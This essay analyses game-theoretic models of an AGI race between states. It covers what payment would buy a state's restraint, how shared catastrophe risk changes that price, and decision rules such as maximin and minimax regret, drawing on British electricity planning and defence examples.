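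In the gamble at the beginning, a state with 100 units that races is equally likely to reach 400 or stay at 100. Suppose it also has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI and ending with 10 units, which leaves a 45% chance of each original outcome. The government that values every unit equally then lowers its price for restraint from 150 units to 126, while the one that values every doubling equally lowers its price from 100 to 48.

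Those prices assume that the danger disappears when the state stops. Suppose instead that its rival keeps racing and is just as likely to lose control, that the disaster would hit both countries equally, and that no payment would be worth anything afterwards. The state faces the same 10% risk whether it races or stops, so the two governments want 200 and 150 units, the same as they wanted for stopping alone when there was no risk.

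A shared danger lowers the price of a state's restraint only if that restraint makes the disaster less likely. Models of the AGI race give different prices mainly because their assumptions about this effect differ.

### Two states that can both pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system. A state that pauses takes every precaution and faces no such risk if it wins. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale.

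The better choice depends on four quantities. The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. Uncertainty, σ, determines how often the less capable state wins. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when they are level. Racing against a rival that pauses adds 0.15 to a state's capability. The winner's advantage, W, is between 0 and 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. The harm to each state from losing control is C, which can be greater than 1.

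The paper's appendix derives how large C must be before a state should pause. Let r be the 15% risk, and let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the rival pauses, the state should pause too when

C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))q − 1

If the rival races, the state should pause only when

C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r)(e^(r/σ) − 1)q − 1

For two level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the loss from a catastrophe must exceed 1.59 to make a state stop alongside its rival and 8.86, more than five times as much, to make it stop alone.

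Roussel and colleagues use the thresholds to define four "worlds". In Preemption both states race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust both would rather pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to. In Subversion the leader is so likely to win that it is willing to pause, and the follower races to overtake it. The table applies their formulas to three sizes of lead, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

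| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| 73% | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | never | above 4.31 |
| 88% | below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

The thresholds are also the points at which a state would stop without payment. Below them, the same formulas give the payment it would want. The next table shows that payment for one of two evenly matched states, as a percentage of the value of a safe win, if the state could keep the payment whatever happened.

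| Cost of lost control, C | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 24% |
| 1 | 7% | 22% |
| 3 | nothing | 16% |
| 5 | nothing | 11% |
| 10 | nothing | nothing |

When one state is well ahead, the buyer may need to pay only the follower. For example, if the leader has an 88% chance of winning and C is 2, the leader pauses without payment, and the follower will also pause for about 9% of the value of a safe win.

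Two changes make pausing easier. If the loser gets 30% of what the winner gets (W = 0.7), the thresholds for level states fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.9. Doubling σ lowers them to 0.76 and 2.16, because racing then does less to decide who wins. σ measures doubt about who will win. Roussel and colleagues interpret it partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula somebody always wins.

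The model has two larger weaknesses. First, it uses 15% for both the risk a racing state takes and the speed it gains, although the two need not be equal. If both were 5%, a level state would need a C of 2.9 to pause alongside its rival, and 5.2 to pause alone. Second, two level states that both "pause" each still have an even chance of building superintelligence safely. The model doesn't assign a value to a world where nobody builds it, so it can't be used to estimate what a state would want in return for agreeing to a permanent ban.

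### A race that has already started

Tan, a finance scholar, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model two states are competing to deploy an AGI worth V, and deploying it costs I. The system is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both states suffer ruin, at a cost of D each. If it is safe, the state that did not deploy it, the follower, still gets a share S of its value. The expected payoffs are

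Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. Leading is better once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose I = 1, π = 0.8, D = 10 and S = 0. A state will deploy once AGI is worth 1.25, even though it breaks even only at 3.75. The two states together break even only at 6.25, because a catastrophe would hit both. If AGI is worth 2, the leader expects to lose 1.4 and the follower expects to lose 2. Both would get zero if neither deployed, but a state that expects its rival to deploy will deploy first if it can, because it would rather lose 1.4 than 2.

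A buyer who wanted one state to stop at this point would have to pay it 0.6, the difference between the two losses. The payment would be the same whether D were 10 or 10,000.

Tan calls the range between 1.25 and 3.75 the "suicide region", and it widens as the danger grows. If D rises from 10 to 100, break-even moves from 3.75 to 26.25 while deployment still starts at 1.25. (He writes the gap as the deployment value minus the break-even value, which becomes more negative as D rises, so his formula for its growth has the wrong sign. The region does widen.)

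A greater danger can even raise the price. Suppose each state thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Each state then sees an extra benefit in leading, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", equal to D multiplied by the difference in safety. This premium raises the payment from 0.6 to 1.6 if D = 10, and to 10.6 if D = 100. The states most afraid of catastrophe would therefore be the hardest to buy out if they trusted their own systems more than their rivals'.

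Nuclear weapons are different because a state that holds back from striking first avoids war if its rival does too. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if the prize exceeded 3.75, and that threshold rises with the damage a war would do.

Tan's remedy is to promise the follower a share, which makes leading less attractive. The share that delays deployment until it is worthwhile for both states together is

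S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

With the numbers above, the share is 2/5, or 40%, and with D = 100 it is 49%. These shares are much larger than the ones that made a pool acceptable to governments with curved utility, partly because Tan's states value every unit equally. He also considers making the leader post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. For the deposit alone to deter the leader, it would have to be 2D, or 20 units for an AGI worth perhaps 2, and Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin.

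### Why the models disagree

A simpler model contains both results. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose careful or accelerated development. The first to get AGI receives A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country is first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

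Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, which is worth 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24. If the rival is careful, accelerating also creates the shared danger, which lowers the country's payoff by c, so the net gain is 24 − c. The country would need a payment of 14 to stay careful if c is 10, and nothing if c is 30. But if the rival has already accelerated, both countries bear c anyway, so the gain from accelerating too, and therefore the price of staying careful, is 24 for any value of c.

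The shared danger lowers the price one for one when the rival holds back and not at all when it races. Abraham and colleagues emphasise the case in which c exceeds 24. The game then changes from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, to a coordination game, in which it is stable for both to be careful or for both to accelerate.

Tan assumes that the rival will deploy and asks who goes first, while Roussel's group assumes that both states can still pause. In the Roussel model, the danger has some effect even on a state whose rival races, because a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of a safe win, a chance that the follower in Tan's model doesn't have.

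Which assumption fits depends on how close AGI is. Before either country can deploy it, each can wait to see what the other does, and Tan agrees that reliable monitoring at this stage would let a leader take its time. Waiting is also valuable in his model because research improves safety. Doubling the research time needed to reach 80% safety raises it to 96%. A leader whose AGI is worth 2 would then gain about 0.5 instead of losing 1.4. Near the end, however, a lagging state might learn from monitoring that its rival is about to win and rush out an unsafe system of its own.

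The RAND study's version with repeated choices suggests why a buyer should not wait until then. Suppose c is 10, so a country would gain 14 by accelerating, and each country picks one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a careful country has on average nine years of ordinary returns first. It will stay careful if those returns exceed a lone accelerator's by about 1.6 a year, which a buyer could supply. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each year, the difference has to be 14 a year. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, likewise finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

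The models also make different predictions about a serious but survivable AI accident. In Roussel's model, such an accident would raise the harm that states expect from losing control, possibly past the threshold at which both would pause. Tan expects it to have little effect, or to speed up the race if each state concludes that only it can be trusted. He notes that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction. But Roussel's model also predicts this if governments put the expected harm below the threshold, so the acceleration doesn't show which model is right.

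### Buying confidence instead of restraint

If two states would pause together but neither trusts the other, a buyer may need to pay only for reassurance. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this a trust dilemma and illustrates it with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

A state in this position should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. It would race only out of fear that its rival will race too, in which case cooperating would yield 0 and racing would yield 1. A third party could remove that fear by guaranteeing slightly more than 1 to any state that cooperates while its rival races. Cooperation would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and if both cooperated, the guarantor would pay nothing. But a state that expects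 its rival to gain complete dominance might doubt that any guarantor could pay.

Katzke and Futerman derive these payoffs from the racers' own premise, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this premise implies three dangers. First, a rival that saw the advantage coming might attack the project. Second, the system would be harder to control, because a decisive lead probably requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to learn how to control it, and a system able to defeat any army would be disastrous if it escaped. Third, even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people who ran it power over their own country, which could end democracy there.

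They argue that a race could avoid the danger of war only if one of three things were true. Rivals might be unaware of what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely given the data centres and electricity it needs. Or rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety.

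The argument that the risk of a shared catastrophe lowers the price is strong against someone who believes AGI would give a decisive advantage, but weak against a government that expects only faster growth. The danger to democracy could raise or lower the price. Voters may see the concentration of power as a drawback of winning, but leaders who expect to hold that power may see it as a benefit and demand a larger payment to give it up.

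Fear for national survival can also make a state accept a risk to all of humanity. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It should therefore go ahead. Money would not easily change this choice because it reduces neither risk. An agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10% would change it without any payment.

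### What governments believe about the danger

The risk of a shared catastrophe can lower the price of restraint only if leaders believe in it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. That disbelief would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also leave the price of restraint as high as if the danger did not exist.

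Leaders who believe there is a risk of shared catastrophe may still accept it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control if the alternative was falling behind, an attitude comparable to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A government that thinks this way considers defeat as bad as extinction, like the team with an enmity of 1 in Armstrong's model. It would accept a lower payment for stopping only if stopping reduced the combined chance of defeat and extinction.

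Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about a shared catastrophe is growing. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind that letter, found in polling that 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, and by May 2024 ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

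Most of this evidence is about scientists and the public, and a government gives up very little by signing a declaration. Roussel and colleagues cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety as a sign of political concern, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Rendall and colleagues find that his administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what its makers want. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven on the model by Roussel's group, concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk.

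Safety research could push the price either way. Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share it even with rivals, because no state wants a rival to lose control. They note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would signal good intentions and make a race less deadly, but that would also make racing more tempting. In the RAND example, research that cut c from 30 to 10 would raise the price of keeping a state careful alongside a careful rival from 0 to 14. A buyer might still welcome the research, because the catastrophe it was paying to prevent would be smaller.

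### Losses with no floor

The models above treat catastrophe as a fixed loss, but the size of that loss depends on the curvature of utility. With γ = 2, no prize could raise a state's utility by more than 1, but losing wealth can lower it without limit. Losing nine-tenths of its wealth lowers its utility by 9, and losing all but a thousandth lowers it by 999.

The state in the earlier example has wealth of 1 and a one-in-five chance of reaching 1,000 by racing. Suppose it also faces a 1% chance of a catastrophe, which an agreement would remove entirely. The table shows the payment the state would want, as a multiple of its wealth. A negative number means that it would pay to stop the race.

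| A 1% chance of catastrophe that leaves | Linear | Logarithmic | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no catastrophe) | 199.8 | 2.98 | 0.25 |
| a tenth of its wealth | 199.8 | 2.89 | 0.12 |
| a hundredth | 199.8 | 2.80 | −0.44 |
| a thousandth | 199.8 | 2.72 | −0.91 |

The risk of catastrophe barely changes the price for a government with linear utility, because it can lose only the 1 unit it has. With γ = 2, the depth of the catastrophe matters more than any feature of the prize. A government that would accept a small payment because extra wealth means little to it may need no payment at all once it takes a small chance of ruin seriously.

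The economist Martin Weitzman took this reasoning to its limit in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). People have only a limited record from which to estimate how widely future consumption could vary. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, not knowing its width gives their forecast a fat tail. The chance that consumption falls by a factor of ten billion might then be only a thousand times smaller than the chance that it falls by a factor of ten. But with γ = 2, each tenfold fall makes an extra unit of consumption a hundred times more valuable. The values grow much faster than the chances shrink, so the expected value of an extra unit in the future is infinite, and people today should give up almost everything to secure it. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

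William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*. He argued that Weitzman's result needs both a fat enough tail and a value of consumption that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He doubted the second condition, because people do not behave as if they would spend unlimited sums to avoid a tiny chance of annihilation. Weitzman accepted that a limit on losses would make the answer finite, but it would then depend heavily on where the limit was set. The table shows the same sensitivity. Jones's calculations avoid the infinity by treating extinction as the loss of everyone's remaining years of life, which have a large but finite value.

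The value of restraint depends on the shape of the loss tail as well as on the floor. Suppose the chance of ending with less than 1/x of present wealth falls as x^(−α). With logarithmic utility, the expected loss is finite for any positive α. With γ above 1, it is finite only if α is greater than γ − 1, so γ = 2 requires an α above 1. For gains, more curvature always helped to make the expected value finite. Choosing a high γ to keep the expected gain finite may therefore make the expected loss infinite.

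If a shared catastrophe counts as an infinite loss and a state's rival races on, racing and restraint both have a value of minus infinity, so expected utility cannot rank them. If the loss is very large but finite, Tan's saviour premium dominates, and small differences in the estimated risk determine whether a state would accept payment. A government that put its own chance of losing control at 9.9% and its rival's at 10% would refuse even a huge payment to let the rival go first. The rival might believe the reverse and refuse for the same reason.

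## How governments can choose when both the best and the worst outcomes are extreme

Expected utility can't rank racing against restraint when both lead to an infinite loss. It can also fail when every possible outcome is finite, if there is no limit to how large the gains and losses could be. A government then needs another decision rule, and its choice of rule can affect the price of restraint more than its estimate of AGI's value does.

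### When the average has no value

*Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek, 2004) builds such a case from the St Petersburg game. The player wins if the coin first lands heads on an odd-numbered toss and loses if it first does so on an even-numbered one. If the first heads comes on toss n, the amount is 2ⁿ/n units, so the first four outcomes are a gain of 2, a loss of 2, a gain of 2.67 and a loss of 4. Multiplied by their probabilities, the outcomes become 1, −½, ⅓, −¼ and so on, which add up to about 0.69 in that order. But nothing in the game fixes the order. Repeatedly adding one gain and then four losses gives a total of zero, and other orders can give any total.

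A planner can ignore the most extreme gains and losses, but the result then depends on where the cutoffs are. Suppose racing brings a 1-in-1,000 chance of gaining 1,000 units, a 1-in-a-million chance of gaining a million, and so on, with the same chances of losing the same amounts. Each gain adds 1 unit to the average and each loss subtracts 1. A planner who counts the first five gains and the first three losses values racing at 2 units, while one who counts three gains and five losses values it at −2. They differ only on whether to count events with a chance of one in a trillion or less, and evidence is unlikely to settle that.

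Lara Buchak's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) describes several repairs. One, by Mark Colyvan, averages the difference between two options across all possible states of the world. This helps a government whose rival will race regardless, because the risk of catastrophe is the same under both options and cancels out, as it did in Tan's model. But if restraint makes the catastrophe less likely, the differences can have endless tails too. Wilkinson's *Flummoxing expectations* (2024) finds that such repairs often give no ranking either, even when the right one seems obvious.

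Remedies for one extreme tail don't fully help when both tails are extreme. A ceiling on utility limits the gains but leaves losses like those in Weitzman's dismal theorem. Ignoring tiny probabilities removes both tails, but somebody has to choose the cutoff.

### One decision under several rules

Some rules need no probabilities at all. Suppose a government can race or accept a deal that limits AI on both sides, and it considers three cases. In the first, it can win the race safely. In the second, its rival is ahead. In the third, the AI escapes its makers' control, and a deal reduces the damage. The payoffs are invented:

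| | Race is winnable | Rival is ahead | AI is uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1,000 | −100 | −1,000 |
| Deal | 200 | 100 | −100 |

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that decision theorists agree on ruling out any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Choosing among the remaining options is the hard part. Neither racing nor the deal can be ruled out this way here, because racing is better in the first case and the deal is better in the other two.

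A government that follows maximin chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. The worst case is −1,000 for racing and −100 for the deal, so the government takes the deal.

Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between an option's outcome and the best outcome available in the same case. If the race is winnable, a government that took the deal is 800 units worse off than it could have been. If the AI is uncontrolled, a government that raced is 900 units worse off. The deal has the smaller maximum regret, so the government again takes it.

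The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs. If the best payoff has weight a, racing scores 1,000a − 1,000(1 − a) and the deal scores 200a − 100(1 − a). Racing scores higher when a is above about 0.53.

If the prize for winning rises from 1,000 to 2,000, the choice under maximin stays the same, because the prize is never the worst case. Under minimax regret the government switches to racing, since taking the deal could leave it 1,800 units worse off than racing. The weight on the best outcome above which Hurwicz's rule favours racing falls to 1/3.

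These rules imply very different prices for restraint. The table shows the smallest payment the government would accept under each rule if the buyer paid the same amount in all three cases. A negative number means the government would itself pay for the deal.

| | Prize of 1,000 | Prize of 2,000 | Prize of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | −900 | −900 | −900 |
| Hurwicz, weight of 0.3 on the best case | −390 | −90 | 299,310 |
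| Minimax regret | −50 | 450 | 499,450 |

If a government uses minimax regret, the payment needed to buy its restraint approaches half the prize, so again no finite payment is enough when the prize is unlimited. A government that uses maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so it can ignore the prize.

It could also treat the three cases as equally likely, which gives racing an average of −33 and the deal an average of 67. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers this assumption arbitrary, because a lack of evidence about the odds is no reason to think they are equal. The averages also depend on how the government lists the cases. If it divided "AI is uncontrolled" into two kinds of accident, the chance it assigns to losing control would rise from a third to a half.

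### Partial knowledge

The economist Charles Manski studies planners who know the limits of a quantity but not where it lies between them. His *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) compares a status quo of known value with a new policy whose value could be higher or lower. A maximin planner always keeps the status quo because the policy's lower limit is below the status quo's value. A planner who minimizes maximum regret acts as if the policy's value were the midpoint of its limits.

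Suppose a government knows that the deal is worth 200 and that racing is worth between −1,000 and 1,000. The midpoint of that range is 0, which is below the value of the deal, so under minimax regret the government takes the deal. If new evidence raised the upper limit to 1,500, the midpoint would be 250 and it would race. Under maximin it would still take the deal, because the worst outcome of racing would be the same.

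Manski's *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) adds that a planner using minimax regret should divide a decision between two options when possible. With the payoffs in the first table, the government would put 800/(800 + 900), or 47%, of its effort into racing and the rest into the deal. Its largest possible regret would fall from 800 to about 424. Raising the prize to 2,000 would increase the racing share to 67%, whereas a government that had to choose one option would switch entirely from the deal to racing.

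A health service can split a decision between two options by giving different treatments to different patients. A partial race to AGI is harder to arrange, and it might carry most of the danger with little chance of the gains. The nearest equivalent may be to limit the most dangerous systems and let other AI development continue.

### When the planner has a range of probabilities

Governments usually know something about the odds. Suppose officials agree that there is a 20% chance that the rival is ahead but put the chance of losing control anywhere from 5% to 40%. In the remaining cases the race is winnable. The expected payoffs are:

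| Chance of losing control | 5% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 680 | 180 | −20 |
| Deal | 165 | 90 | 60 |

Racing and taking the deal are equally good when the chance is about 35%. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even test when officials can set rough limits on the chance. If officials were sure the chance was below 30%, the government could race without a better estimate, and if they were sure it was above 40%, the government could take the deal. A range from 5% to 40% includes the break-even point, so the test doesn't settle the choice.

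Most people dislike such gaps in their knowledge, as Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they expect fewer than 30 black balls. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they expect more than 30. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

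Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a decision rule in 1989. The planner calculates each option's expected value under every plausible set of probabilities, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. Here the lowest values are −20 for racing and 60 for the deal, so the government takes the deal. The rule requires officials to give an honest range of probabilities, and its main weakness is that only the least favourable figure counts. If the most pessimistic adviser lowered the estimate from 40% to 30%, the government would race.

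Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a less abrupt rule in 2005. The government gives each expert's forecast a weight, calculates the expected value under each forecast, and averages the results in a way that counts low values more heavily. Suppose it gives equal weight to an expert who says 5% and an expert who says 40%. By a plain average, racing is worth 330 and the deal about 113. Now suppose a further unit of loss matters twice as much each time a forecast's expected value falls by 100. Racing is then worth the same as a certain 79 and the deal the same as a certain 103, so the government takes the deal. If the expected value has to fall by 200 for a further loss to matter twice as much, racing is worth 156 and the deal 108, so the government races. The government has to choose both the weights and how much more heavily to count low values. Critics ask why a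 government that can assign weights to its experts shouldn't use the plain average.

Buchak's own theory, risk-weighted expected utility, applies even when the probabilities are precise. It starts with an option's worst payoff and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious planner might square the chance. With a 30% chance of losing control, racing pays at least −1,000, has a 70% chance of paying at least 900 more, and has a 50% chance of paying another 1,100. Its value is

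−1,000 + 0.49 × 900 + 0.25 × 1,100 = −284,

while the deal is worth 23. The ordinary averages were 180 and 90, so the planner's caution reverses the choice. The government would need to agree on one function to represent its citizens' attitudes to risk, and citizens may disagree about it.

The main objection to such theories is that planners may not keep to their own plans. Suppose a government has an even chance of receiving 100 units and otherwise must choose between a sure 100 and an 80% chance of 160. If it squares the chances, it values a plan to take the sure 100 at 100 and a plan to gamble at about 91, so it promises to take the sure 100. If it later has to choose, it values the gamble at 0.64 × 160, or about 102, and breaks the promise, although nothing unexpected has happened. A potential partner would worry about signing an AI agreement with such a government.

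Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, relies less on formulas. Analysts test a plan in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They might find that the deal fails mainly when the race is winnable, and design a temporary limit that ends once tests show that the systems are controllable. If this limit were worth 500, 50 and −150 in the three cases, its largest regret would be 500, compared with 800 and 900 for the original options. The government would need a good enough simulation of an AGI race, which nobody has, and the answer would depend partly on how the analysts defined failure.

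*CSNP* (Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), a review for Britain's electricity system operator, describes a related method called robust Bayesian analysis, which looks for an option that is best or nearly best under every plausible set of probabilities. At probabilities between 5% and 40%, the deal can be worse than racing by as much as 515 units, but racing is never worse than the deal by more than 80. A government using this method would probably race, while Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule led to the deal on the same figures.

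### When planning for the worst is reasonable

American regulators weigh costs against benefits, but Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes a gap in this method when nobody can reliably estimate the chance of harm. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, would fill this gap. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) reports that the rule has had no formal role in US regulation. He thinks it is generally a terrible idea and attractive only under certain conditions, such as when officials can't estimate the odds.

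His 2024 article draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that maximin is plausible when the chooser can't estimate the odds, cares little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend precaution against climate change.

An AGI race easily meets the last condition if losing control could mean extinction. A government with γ = 2 may also meet the condition about gains, but one with linear utility will not.

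Sunstein thinks real policies rarely meet the condition about gains. Eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate large benefits to health and safety, including what he calls possible "miracles". A society that spent heavily to avoid every conceivable catastrophe might have nothing left for less extreme but far more likely dangers. He also points out that earlier writers applied maximin to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that those examples now look mistaken.

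Sunstein says officials should ask how much worse one worst case is than the other, and what they would give up to avoid it. In the first table, the deal avoids 900 units of loss and gives up 800 of possible gain, so his test gives no clear answer. He considers strong protection against a possible catastrophe, including one from AI, reasonable where waiting for better information would be unwise.

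### Who names the worst case

Supporters of racing can also use maximin, because losing the race is a worst case too. Suppose the rival cheats on the deal when it is ahead, and the state that held back ends up under its control:

| | Race is winnable | Rival is ahead | AI is uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1,000 | −100 | −1,000 |
| Deal | 200 | −2,000 | −100 |

The worst case is now −1,000 for racing and −2,000 for the deal, so a government that uses maximin will race. It will also race if it uses minimax regret or Hurwicz's rule with any weight. An opponent of racing can answer that losing control means extinction and change the −1,000 to −10,000, which makes the deal the maximin choice again. Either side can win the argument by naming a larger loss, much as the adviser in the discussion of Pascal's mugging won by naming a larger prize.

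A buyer could change this by making cheating impossible. If inspections raised the deal's worst outcome from −2,000 back to 100, a government that uses maximin would accept the deal without payment.

Maximin also gives strange results when one case is terrible under either option. Suppose a defeated state loses 1,990 units if it raced and 2,000 if it took the deal. A government using maximin will race to save those 10 units, even if racing could lose it 900 in another case. Under minimax regret it takes the deal, because 10 units is small next to 900. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as one reason planners prefer minimax regret.

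They also show that officials can manipulate regret by adding options that nobody will choose. In the first table, the deal's largest regret was 800 and racing's was 900, so the government chose the deal. Suppose an official then proposes a crash programme that ignores safety and yields 1,200 if the race is winnable, −500 if the rival is ahead and −2,000 if control is lost. Its largest regret is 1,900, so the government rejects it. But the deal now falls 1,000 short of the best option in the winnable case, while racing's largest regret is still 900, so adding the rejected programme makes the government switch from the deal to racing.

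### What governments do in practice

The best-documented official use of minimax regret is in British electricity planning, where officials call it Least Worst Regret. The government buys generating capacity ahead of each winter. Buying too little risks blackouts, and buying too much wastes money. The EMR Panel, the independent experts who check the calculations, recommended the rule for choosing among many scenarios.

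Anderson and Zachary examined the 2015 calculation, which used five main scenarios and 14 variations. The two most extreme variations determined its target of 47.8 gigawatts. Changing any of the other 17 scenarios would have made no difference unless it became more extreme than those two. Anderson and Zachary conclude that the rule replaces arbitrary probabilities with an arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Similarly, the energy regulator, Ofgem, worried in 2016 that a single scenario, "Gone Green", could make investments in power lines look worthwhile when they weren't, according to a methodology review published by NESO, the National Energy System Operator.

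The rule was still in use in 2026. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) accepted NESO's recommendation to add 0.4 gigawatts to the result for the winter of 2027–28, to keep the same level of caution as in earlier years. The panel called the addition ad hoc and asked for a more formal method based on probabilities. Palmer and colleagues had already recommended replacing the rule in NESO's network planning, partly because it was too cautious for the investments Britain needs to move to clean energy.

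The panel also presumes that NESO leans towards buying too much capacity, because it would lose some of its reputation in a blackout but pays nothing for unneeded capacity, though the panel found no evidence of serious abuse. A security agency advising on AI has a similar but stronger incentive to oppose restraint, because people would blame it for losing a race but might not survive to blame it if winning one led to a global catastrophe.

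In climate policy, minimax regret has mostly been a tool for researchers. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) treats it as one of several reasonable criteria for planning under uncertainty and cites a 2022 study that Manski co-wrote. That study applied the rule to disagreements about climate models and how heavily to discount the future, and it favoured a fairly low discount rate of about 2%. Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to keep warming well below 2°C, which works more like a limit on bad outcomes than the result of a cost-benefit analysis.

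Defence planners often work from scenarios. In 1993 the Pentagon sized its forces to fight two major regional wars at nearly the same time, using hypothetical attacks by Iraq and North Korea as its examples. In 2016 RAND researchers applied robust decision-making to the American military's mix of air-to-ground weapons, but only as a demonstration.

Worst-case reasoning has had more influence in crises. After the September 2001 attacks, according to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. The following year, American officials arguing for action against Iraq warned that the first proof of an Iraqi bomb might be a mushroom cloud. After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme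 in 1991.
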